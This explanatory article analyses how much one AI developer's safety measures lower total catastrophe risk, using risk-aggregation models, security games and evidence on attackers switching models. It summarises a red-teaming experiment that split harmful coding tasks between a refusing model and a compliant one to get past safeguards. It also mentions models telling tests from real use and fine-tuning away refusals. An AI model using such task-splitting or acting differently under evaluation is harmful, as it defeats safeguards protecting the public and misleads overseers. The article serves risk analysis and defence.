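# How much one AI developer's safety measures reduce total risk

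## What does it mean for one developer to reduce total risk?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Several companies do this, and each decides for itself, within the law, how carefully to test a model, which requests the model should refuse and when to release it. Some possible harms would extend beyond one company's customers. An epidemic engineered with a model's help, for example, would reach people everywhere, whichever company had built the model. A developer can therefore make its own systems much safer and still leave the world nearly as exposed to such harms as before. It can also make other companies' systems safer by publishing its methods or setting an example.

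People who build and study AI disagree about how large the combined effect is. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company that builds AI carefully can lower the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues instead that each additional frontier system adds another chance of disaster, and that other people's recklessness does not excuse building it.

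### The developers

There is no single agreed definition of frontier AI. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, uses the looser sense of "particularly capable" general-purpose AI. Ability is the better guide for questions of harm, because a model can be highly capable and still fall below the Californian threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about a seventeenth of that threshold. Yet it scored 148 on the group's combined index of ability, against 150 for OpenAI's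 GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier.

The United States has few major AI developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, names three companies that began as AI labs (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and four technology giants that build their own models (Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). He judges that the frontier is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of developers, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and new ones come from unexpected industries. The food-delivery company Meituan, for example, entered in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul counts this dispersal as a national strength, since one company's failure would not remove China from the race. It is a drawback for safety, because no small group of companies can make promises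 on behalf of everyone who might build a dangerous model.

Developers also differ in whether they release their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can watch for abuse and cut off users. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and the developer cannot recall the copies. People usually modify these models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. Fine-tuning can teach a model a specialty, but it can also remove the refusals that the original developer trained in.

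The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best private ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 as the time since a publicly available private model first reached the same score. The gap was 93 days for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the strongest American one. Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months over the first part of 2026. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI put it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag for Chinese models could grow to up to nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. All these estimates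 compare released models, and as Raschka notes, private labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

### Four kinds of safety measure

Most of the discussion focuses on two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance to break into a hospital's computers or to develop a biological weapon. Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The danger of losing control depends largely on alignment, which Bengio and colleagues define as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

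To prevent misuse, developers use safeguards that restrict access to a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, describes classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, and bounties for people who find a way past the safeguards. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records tests in which sophisticated attackers got past such safeguards about half of the time when given ten attempts.

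Training for good behaviour changes the model itself. The developer rewards some responses and penalises others, so that the finished model tends to refuse harmful requests and does not deceive its users or sabotage their work. Anthropic shapes its models with a public document it calls a constitution, and promises in its policy to check the results systematically, including by inspecting the model's inner workings.

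Securing the model's weights keeps thieves, foreign intelligence services and dishonest employees from copying the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers and fine-tune away its refusals, so a single theft can undo the other precautions.

A developer can also delay a system's release, offer it only to a few vetted customers, or stop training until a problem is understood. These measures cost the most in lost sales.

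These measures depend on other companies to very different degrees. Refusing to help someone build a weapon protects the public only to the extent that the person can't get equally good help elsewhere. Good security prevents a new, unsupervised copy of the model, which has some value whatever rivals do, but less once a similar model is free to download. Training that keeps a model from getting out of control removes one possible source of catastrophe but not the others. The value of a delay depends almost entirely on what everyone else does in the meantime.

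### Total, own and marginal risk

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. It is easier to reason about when the harm is fixed, for example as an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people, so that only its probability varies. Total risk is then the probability of that harm from all developers' AI systems combined. Own risk is the part of that probability that comes from one developer's systems, with other developers' systems held fixed.

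A developer can greatly reduce its own risk while reducing total risk only slightly. Suppose ten households live in a wooden building. Each has a heater with a 1% chance of starting a fire in a given winter, and any fire would destroy the whole building. If the heaters fail independently, the chance that the building burns is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. If one household buys a heater that is ten times safer, its own risk falls by 90%, but the building's risk falls only from 9.6% to 8.7%, a reduction of less than a tenth. If three neighbours see the new heater and buy one too, the building's risk drops to 6.2%, and the three neighbours account for about three times as much of the reduction as the first household.

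Real developers contribute unequally to total risk, and their risks are correlated. *Marginal risk is BS* puts the number of frontier developers at three to ten, "depending on how you count", which would naively give each a third to a tenth of the total. The same post acknowledges that this is too simple, partly because companies that use similar technology are likely to fail in similar ways. The most careful developer also has less of its own risk left to remove, so larger reductions may be possible at other companies.

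Marginal risk is the increase in risk that a model causes relative to a stated baseline, so its size depends heavily on which baseline is chosen. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several that are in use or under discussion: what humans can do at the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Suppose a new model gives a novice real help with a pathogen, and a rival's model offering the same help is already on the market. The new model's marginal risk is large compared with the world of 2023 but may be close to nothing compared with the rival's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed companies' policies and found that they do not always make clear which comparison they intend. Microsoft's policy is to weigh the capability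 a model adds over existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

Total risk can be very large even when the marginal risk is small. If an eleventh household moves into the wooden building with another worn-out heater, it adds about 0.9 percentage points to a risk of 9.6%. The first ten households built up that 9.6% through additions of about the same size.

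### How one developer changes the others' risk

When each developer's risk is small, total risk is close to the sum of the individual risks. The effect of one developer's safety measure on total risk is then the change in that developer's own risk plus any changes the measure causes in the risk from other developers. The measure usually reduces the developer's own risk, but it can raise or lower the risk from the many other developers.

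A spillover is a change in other developers' risk that one developer's safety work causes. Published techniques are the most direct route. A company describes a way to make models refuse dangerous requests, and its rivals copy it for a fraction of what it cost to develop. Norms work less directly. If one company tests its models for help with biological weapons and publishes the results, customers, journalists and job applicants may start to ask why another does not, which is the core of what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Staff also take habits and know-how with them when they change employers, and companies that compete for the same researchers have a reason to offer the working practices those researchers want. Law has the widest effect because it can make one company's practice a requirement for every developer, including those that would not follow another company's example.

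Substitution and racing also reduce the benefit. In substitution, a user refused by one model gets the same help from another. Racing begins with the safety tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. A developer that accepts this tax may lose ground to rivals that do not, and those rivals may then set the pace for the field. Anthropic's policy now starts from the observation that catastrophic risk depends on many developers.

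Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure makes you feel safer. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. Similarly, an AI company with a better way to detect misbehaviour may give its models more freedom or release them sooner, which offsets part of the safety gain. This can happen at the company that invented the method and at every company that adopts it.

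Capability leakage is the use of safety work to make AI systems more powerful or to build them sooner. For example, a method that makes a model follow its user's intentions more reliably also makes it a better product, which attracts money for the next, more capable model. Amodei writes that a leading company has more power to pull others towards good practice, but he concedes a related drawback, that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

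### What kinds of evidence exist

Formal models of the sort economists use start from assumptions about what developers want and know, and derive how they would behave. They can show that an effect is possible and under which conditions it changes direction, but the numbers that go into them have to come from elsewhere. In case histories, researchers trace what other companies did after one company published a technique, delayed a model or released its weights. Causation is hard to establish this way, since two companies that adopt the same practice in the same year may both be responding to a new law or an alarming incident.

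Surveys of practice compare what developers do or promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what the companies' published policies have in common. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades the companies and gives Anthropic the highest overall mark, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind also among the top scorers. A good grade is evidence that a company has made an effort and perhaps lowered its own risk. It is not evidence about whether total risk fell, because a company could earn full marks while its rivals raced ahead or people who would have used its model for attacks switched to another.

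Experiments come closest to measuring risk itself. In an uplift study, researchers give some participants access to an AI model and others only a baseline such as internet search, then compare how well each group does at a task. This measures how much the model helps a person, but not whether that person would have found another model or how the developer's rivals would respond to a stricter safeguard. Even these narrow measurements are getting harder to trust because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

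None of these methods can show what would have happened if a given developer had not existed. If nobody had founded Anthropic, its researchers might have worked at OpenAI or Google and made those companies more careful, faster, or both. Its customers would have bought other models. Some of its safety techniques might have appeared elsewhere a year later, or not at all. There is also no unaffected group of frontier developers to use as a comparison, since they all hire from the same pool and read the same papers. A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of low risk, because they would be likely whether the yearly risk were one in a thousand or one in fifty.

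Amodei writes that Anthropic's track record "validates the overall strategy". The record can show that the company gave up revenue for safety, or that rivals copied one of its practices. But nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so the claim that it has lowered total risk can't be checked directly. Neither can the opposite charge, that it has made the world more dangerous by speeding up the technology.

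## How do the risks from several developers add up?

Nobody can observe the world without a particular developer, but we can calculate how much that developer's safety would matter if we assume a rule for how risks combine. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 10% chance of causing the same catastrophe within some fixed period. If one of them makes its systems perfectly safe, total risk might fall by two-fifths, by about a sixth, or not at all, depending on how the five risks combine.

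### Independent hazards

Hazards are independent when one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. The heaters in the wooden building worked this way. To find total risk, take the chance that every developer avoids the catastrophe and subtract it from one:

P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the own risk of developer i, and Π means multiplying the terms for all the developers together. If five developers each have an own risk of 10%, the chance that all of them avoid the catastrophe is 0.9⁵, or 59.0%, which leaves a total risk of 41.0%. If one developer cuts its own risk to zero, the other four still produce a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. Cutting one developer's own risk by 10 percentage points therefore reduces total risk by only 6.6 points.

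To see where the other 3.4 points went, separate developer 1 from the rest:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × Π(1 − pⱼ)

If developer 1 cuts its own risk by some amount, total risk falls by that amount times Π(1 − pⱼ), where the product now covers only the other developers. This product is the chance that none of them causes the catastrophe. Developer 1's cut makes a difference only in that case, since otherwise the catastrophe happens anyway. In the example, the product is 65.6%, so a 10-point cut lowers total risk by 6.6 points.

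One developer's safety measures reduce total risk less when its rivals are riskier. If each of five developers has a 50% chance of causing the catastrophe, total risk is 96.9%. Perfect safety at one of them cuts its own risk by 50 points but lowers the total by only 3.1 points, to 93.8%. If each has a 1% chance instead, perfect safety at one lowers total risk from 4.9% to 3.9%, which is nearly the full point that the developer cut from its own risk. This pattern is in tension with the idea of founding a careful company because the others are reckless.

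Treating developers' risks as independent is a reasonable first guess for accidents that begin inside one company, such as an AI model escaping control through a fault in that company's monitoring. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the same multiplication as the base case of a formal model. In that model, developers divide computing power between performance, which improves their chance of winning a contest, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely.

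### When the first system decides

Some people expect the first AI system above a certain level of ability to settle what happens afterwards, either because it does irreversible damage or because it can stop dangerous successors. In that case only the winner's risk counts:

P = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here wᵢ is the chance that developer i arrives first, and Σ means the terms are added up. If every developer's own risk is 10%, total risk is also 10%. If a developer with a 40% chance of arriving first becomes perfectly safe, total risk falls to 6%, because somebody else has a 60% chance of arriving first and then a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe. In this model, the reduction is always the developer's chance of arriving first times the cut in its own risk, however risky its rivals are.

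If the same developer shut down instead of becoming safe, its 40% chance of arriving first would pass to its rivals, and total risk would stay at 10%. With independent hazards, shutting down and becoming perfectly safe reduce total risk by the same amount. The argument that careful people should build the most powerful systems themselves therefore depends on something like the first-arrival rule. It also depends on the careful developer keeping its chance of arriving first. If safety work reduced that chance from 40% to 10%, total risk would be 9% instead of 6%.

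Jensen and colleagues also solved their model with risk coming only from the winner, which changed their advice about which developer should get cheaper computing power to prevent a disaster. When only the winner poses a risk, and one developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its competitor does, it is better to help the more worried developer. This no longer holds reliably when every developer carries an independent risk. Even when only the winner poses a risk, helping a developer that is only somewhat more worried often makes a disaster more likely. These results are patterns in numerical solutions of a simplified model at selected parameter values, not theorems.

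*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) ties risk to the leading developer in another way. In its model of two competing firms, the chance of disaster depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutions' readiness. The threshold rises at a fixed rate, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Because only the leader's distance from the threshold matters, a firm in second place can't reduce the danger in this model by holding back its own system.

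### When the weakest safeguard decides

A person who wants a model's help with an attack needs only one model that will give it. If attackers can always find and use the least protected system, total risk equals the largest of the individual risks:

P = max pᵢ

If five developers each pose a 10% risk, total risk is 10%, and it stays at 10% when one of them reduces its risk to zero. Improving one developer's safeguards reduces total risk only while they are weaker than everyone else's. If one developer posed a 10% risk and the other four 4%, eliminating the risk from the worst one would reduce total risk only to 4%. This rule describes misuse by attackers who can choose freely among models, though real attackers may not know which model is weakest or be able to use it.

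Economists have studied the same structure in public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Jack Hirshleifer, in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a correction to his 1983 paper, wrote the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, meaning that the amount of the good everyone enjoys, X, equals the smallest individual contribution. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells Hirshleifer's main illustration, a low-lying island called Anarchia where each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. When the sea rises above the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island.

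People have one good reason to contribute under this rule, since a resident who skimps on the dyke also floods their own house. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed in laboratory experiments that free riding, or enjoying the good without contributing, is least common when the weakest contribution determines the outcome, as predicted. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) is less encouraging about groups whose members differ. Nobody gains by doing more than the least motivated member, so the member with the lowest benefit relative to cost sets the standard. When costs vary, adding members makes the system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very costly. By the same logic, the weakest member of a group of dozens of Chinese developers and several American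 ones is likely to be weaker than the weakest of three companies.

Brooks objects that the island does not fit the rule. A resident can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the inland side, and stay dry whatever the neighbour does. This costs more, because in his two-person example separate protection requires dykes along five sides in total, while joint protection requires four. Society can likewise protect itself against AI misuse in ways that work whichever model the attacker used. For instance, a hospital that repairs its own software is safer from attackers using any developer's model. The more of this protection exists, the less total risk depends on the weakest developer's safeguards.

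### When one system protects against the others

AI systems can provide some of that protection themselves. A system that finds flaws in widely used software can help the owners fix them before an attacker exploits them with a different model. Suppose the perfectly safe developer also offers this kind of help, and it lowers each of the four rivals' risks from 10% to 7.5%. If the remaining hazards are independent, total risk is 1 − 0.925⁴, or 26.8%. In this example, the help lowers total risk by 7.6 percentage points, from 34.4% to 26.8%, which is more than the 6.6 points the developer achieved by making its own systems safe, from 41.0% to 34.4%.

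The extreme version is what Hirshleifer called a best-shot good, where only the largest contribution counts. Varian compares it to a city with several walls, where only the highest one matters. It is usually most efficient for whoever can build most cheaply to do all the work. One excellent defensive system might then be enough for everyone, even if most developers contributed nothing. But Harrison and Hirshleifer expected and found the most free riding in this case, so a company that supplies good defences may leave its rivals with less reason to develop any.

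The 2.5-point reduction for each rival is an assumption. The actual reduction could be smaller if the owners of vulnerable systems don't install the repairs, or if attackers gain access to the ability to find flaws, which is just as useful to them. This kind of protection works well against cyberattacks, because a defender can act first and apply the same repair to many machines. It would do less against a released pathogen with no vaccine.

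### Shared techniques and shared flaws

Suppose instead that one of the five developers publishes a technique that reduces a developer's own risk from 10% to 8%. If the developers' risks are independent and only the inventor uses the technique, total risk falls from 41.0% to 39.6%. If all five use it, total risk falls to 34.1%, slightly lower than if one developer had eliminated its own risk and the other four had stayed at 10%.

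| How risks combine | All five at 10% | One developer at zero | All five at 8% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent hazards | 41.0% | 34.4% | 34.1% |
| First to arrive decides (the safe developer has a 40% chance) | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Weakest safeguard decides | 10% | 10% | 8% |

How much a single holdout matters also depends on how the risks combine. If four developers adopt the technique and the fifth stays at 10%, total risk is 35.5% when the hazards are independent, so most of the reduction remains. When the weakest safeguard determines total risk, the holdout keeps it at 10% and the technique doesn't reduce it.

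If every developer trains its models in a similar way and the method has a hidden flaw, several systems may also fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, one flaw accounts for all the risk, so either all five systems cause the catastrophe or none does. Total risk is then 10%, far below the 41.0% for independent hazards. If one developer avoids the flaw, total risk stays at 10% because the other four systems still fail together.

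Suppose five developers have risks that are partly shared. There is a 5% chance of a flaw that makes every system fail, and each developer also has a separate risk of about 5.3%, so its overall risk is 10%. Total risk is then 27.5%. If one developer becomes perfectly safe, even from the common flaw, total risk falls to 23.5%. That is a reduction of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 6.6 if the risks were independent. Removing the common flaw from all five systems lowers total risk almost as much, to 23.7%, even though each developer still has more than half of its original risk. As the risks share more of their cause, a developer reduces total risk less by protecting only itself and more by finding and publishing a fix.

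Language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. In a set of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which would raise agreement above chance anyway, but that can't easily explain why agreement grows with accuracy.

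The same pattern appears in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect match. It suggests that the models resemble each other because they have overlapping training data from the internet, similar training on human feedback and the same basic design. In an experiment described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as expected.

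None of these studies measured catastrophes, and two models can give the same wrong answer in a quiz without sharing a tendency to escape human control. But the studies do make it a poor default to assume that models fail independently, especially in plans that use one company's model to catch another's mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that layered defences depend on their parts failing under different conditions. Kim and colleagues found, for example, that models acting as judges overrated the accuracy of weaker models, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake. The 26.8% in the earlier example would be too optimistic if the protecting system failed in the same situations as the systems it was meant to guard against.

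### Why one developer's care depends on the others'

So far we have treated the rivals' risks as fixed, but companies choose how much to spend on safety, and whether the spending is worthwhile depends partly on what they expect others to do. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) analyses this choice using the example of airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline can screen the bags it checks in itself, but has no time to examine those that arrive on connecting flights.

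In the two-airline version, each airline has income Y and can pay c for screening. Without screening, it has a probability p of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, causing a loss of L, and a probability q of passing a bomb to the other airline, whose screening gives no protection against it.

| | B screens | B does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **A screens** | A: Y − c<br>B: Y − c | A: Y − c − qL<br>B: Y − pL |
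| **A does not screen** | A: Y − pL<br>B: Y − c − qL | A: Y − pL − (1 − p)qL<br>B: Y − pL − (1 − p)qL |

The factor (1 − p) appears because a plane can be destroyed only once, so a bomb from the other airline does extra damage only if a bomb in the airline's own luggage has not already destroyed the plane.

Kunreuther and Heal work through a case with p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185. If B screens, A screens too, because screening costs 185 and not screening carries an expected loss of 200. If B does not screen, A's total expected cost is 285 with screening and 280 without, so A does not screen either. This gives two Nash equilibria, situations in which neither airline gains by changing its choice alone. Either both screen and pay 185 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280. Both equilibria exist whenever c is between pL(1 − q) and pL, here 180 and 200. Below 180, each airline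 screens whatever the other does. Above 200, neither screens, although both would be better off if they both screened, as long as screening cost less than 280.

A catastrophe that hits everyone is closer to the paper's example of a computer network, where a virus that enters through one machine can damage all the others. The incentive to protect one machine then approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. For five developers with a 10% risk each, the model implies that a developer would pay up to 10% of its potential loss for perfect safety if its four rivals were already safe. If all four were unprotected, it would pay only 6.6%, because its investment helps only if none of them causes a catastrophe, which also limits its effect on total risk. If safety costs 8% of the potential loss, either all five invest or none does.

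Even the better equilibrium may fall short of what the public would want, because each company considers only its own losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could ruin the whole industry while its competitors bear most of the losses, so developers will take much less care than would be efficient. Good intentions would not fully solve the problem, because the more companies there are judging separately whether a system is safe to release, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly decide that it is. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

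The AI development game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same two outcomes. All developers working safely and all cutting corners are both equilibria when a developer that always cuts corners has about a 52% to 92% chance of losing everything. Below that range only corner-cutting is stable, and above it only safety is. The exact limits depend on the game's prizes and are a poor guide to real companies, but they show how high a developer's own risk may have to be before competitors choose safety without coordinating.

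When two equilibria exist, one participant may be able to move the whole group from the bad one to the good one. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, call this tipping and give an example with three airlines. Screening would cost two of them 85 each, but each gains only 71.25 from it while nobody else screens. The third airline is a much greater danger to the others. Once it starts screening, the value of screening to each of the other two rises to 90, and both follow. Sometimes the change spreads in steps, where one firm's switch leads a second to switch, and the two together lead a third to do so.

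Heal and Kunreuther prove that if each firm is equally likely to harm any of the others, the smallest group able to tip the rest consists of the firms that impose the greatest risks on them. This limits the support that tipping gives to the race to the top, because a developer that has always been careful cannot tip others by becoming careful. It could still influence them by publishing techniques or pressing for laws, but under this model a change of policy at a careless competitor would achieve more.

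### Can one developer call its share small?

David Scott Krueger started a dispute with his rough estimate, in *Marginal risk is BS*, that each frontier developer accounts for a third to a tenth of the total risk. He argues that dividing a chance of human extinction by three or even ten would hardly make it acceptable. He compares AI companies to laboratories that modify viruses. If poor security gives one laboratory a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, he argues, it is not excused because another laboratory is equally careless.

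A reader replied with a scenario in which the added risk is far smaller than a third. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone, and each has a 10% chance of aligning it well enough to prevent this. The first system built decides the outcome, since a well-aligned one would stop dangerous successors. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. Most of the risk would exist with just one developer.

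Krueger accepted the correction and added a footnote to the post. When two systems would each have killed everyone, removing one changes nothing, so dividing the total risk by the number of developers overstates each one's effect. He noted that the division works better when the risks are small. In the five-developer example, if each developer independently poses a 1% risk, removing one eliminates 19.6% of the total, close to the fifth that simple division gives. At 10% each, removing one eliminates 16%, and at 50% each, only 3.2%.

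The reader's figure measures the harm of having a third developer at all, not how much good that developer could do by being safe. On the same assumptions, if one of the three stayed in the race and aligned its system perfectly, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 89.3% to 59.5%, a reduction about ten times as large as if it had left. This larger benefit depends entirely on a safe winner being able to stop everyone else. If it could not, and the three hazards were independent, either leaving or becoming safe would lower the risk only from 97.8% to 92.2%.

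When the risks are large, the marginal shares add up to less than the total. If five developers each pose an independent risk of 50%, the total risk is 96.9%, but one developer's departure would lower it by only 3.1 points. The five shares add up to 15.6 points. They leave out most of the risk because each is calculated assuming the other four developers remain. Krueger similarly notes that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, even if each increase looks small. He also warns that an additional developer may intensify competition and lead the others to take more risk. Its effect would then be larger than a calculation that holds the others' risks fixed would show.

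## If one developer blocks misuse, do attackers turn to another's model?

Safeguards against misuse usually reduce total risk by less than they reduce the risk from the developer's own models, because some of the people who are refused turn to other models. The size of the difference depends on how many give up instead and on how good the other models are.

Suppose 100 people try to use one developer's model for an attack, and its help would give each a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, about 10 attacks succeed. Now suppose safeguards stop 80 of the 100. The other 20 still get help, and about two succeed. Of the 80 who were stopped, 20 give up and 60 switch to a weaker model that gives each a 4% chance, which adds 2.4 successful attacks, for a total of 4.4. The safeguards reduce the risk from the developer's own model by 80%, but the total risk by only 56%. If all 80 switched to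 a model that helped them just as much, the total would still be about 10.

### From a refusal to a rival's model

One developer's refusal matters more when few other models can do what the attacker needs. Almost any recent model can write a convincing fraudulent email, but a long attack on a well-defended network may require one of the two or three most capable models in the world.

The attacker also needs a model that won't refuse to help. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model's safeguards let it help develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models CAISI compared it with.

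Switching can take money, time and skill. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately needs suitable hardware and some technical knowledge, though the hardware is becoming less of an obstacle. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less. An attacker can also rent computing time, which can be cheaper than staying with the careful developer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated attacks against company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a test run of a fixed length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the least capable of the three, but it might be enough for an attacker with an easy target.

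Substitution is mainly a problem for misuse. A person who gets harmful medical advice from a chatbot wasn't looking for harmful advice, and won't look for it elsewhere if the chatbot improves. Williams and colleagues point out that harms like this grow with the number of people who use a flawed model. One developer's improvement therefore protects its own users whatever its rivals do.

### When would a safeguard add nothing?

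Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) set out three conditions that would have to hold for misuse risk to stay the same if a developer lowered its safeguards to a rival's level. They assume the two models are equally capable. If all three conditions held, the developer's extra safeguards would not be reducing misuse risk.

| Condition | What it requires | GovAI's verdict |
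|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Attackers know about the rival's less protected model | Questionable |
| Low switching costs | Attackers can move to that model with little trouble | Questionable |
| No complementarities | Attackers gain nothing from using both models together | Unlikely |

Attackers may fail the awareness condition because they use the product they have heard of. Someone who doesn't know which model is least protected may try a famous one, get refused, and not realise that an obscure one would have helped. Safeguards on the most popular products therefore probably do more good than equally strict ones on a little-known model. This protection is fragile, since many attackers can learn of a less protected model from a single news story or forum post.

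Williams and colleagues think switching to another model is probably easy in most cases. Their main exception is a move from a private model to an open-weight one, which can require computing power and technical work. That would stop an impulsive amateur more often than an organised criminal group, which can pay somebody to set the model up once and then use it many times. A safeguard can therefore prevent many attempts but do little to stop the attackers most likely to succeed.

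Williams and colleagues are most critical of the condition that two models add nothing to each other. Models have different strengths, so an attacker who can use both may achieve something that neither model could do alone. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment as evidence.

### Combining a careful model with a careless one

That experiment, reported in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), paired leading models of the time with weaker open-weight ones. The leading models were capable but refused harmful requests, while the weaker ones mostly complied but often lacked the skill to do the job. The researchers split harmful tasks, giving the leading model a difficult part that looked innocent and the weaker model an easier part that was openly harmful.

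One task was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers tested 300 cases, made up of 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded in 43% of cases when used together. Neither succeeded in more than about 3% alone, even when the researchers split the task in the same way and gave both parts to one model. The gain therefore came from combining the models, not just from splitting up the work.

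The gain varied widely between pairs. Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, succeeded in 24% of cases without help and in 50% with Claude 3 Opus. Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%. Success generally increased with the ability of both models, so Jones and colleagues expected the danger to grow. They used GPT-4 to judge the results and Claude to write the problems, so the exact percentages may be somewhat off, but neither choice is likely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

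The experiment does not quite match GovAI's condition, which concerns two poorly protected models. Here the leading model kept all its safeguards and never produced anything openly harmful. An attacker whom a careful developer's model refuses may keep using it for the innocent-looking work and go elsewhere only for the rest. The model can then add to total risk even if it refuses every request it recognises as dangerous. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test their models in combination with others, and repeat the tests when new models appear, because a rival's release can change what a model already on the market can be used to do.

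### How many months does a safeguard buy?

A safeguard on a leading model does the most good while no unguarded model can do the same work. After that, it helps only against attackers who don't know about the unguarded model or can't use it. One measure of how long unguarded models take to catch up is the lag between the best private models and the best open-weight ones. General estimates of this lag mostly run from three to eight months, but the relevant lag is in the ability an attacker wants. Among dangerous abilities, hacking has the best measurements.

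| Source | Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | about 8 months |
| CAISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates disagree partly because they use different tests. AISI found a lag of four months on short hacking tasks but nearly seven on simulated attacks, which require a model to plan and carry out many steps. It regards the longer figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared 17 sets of test questions and found a lag of eight to ten months where the questions were secret but only four to six where they were public. One plausible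 reason is that developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or by accident.

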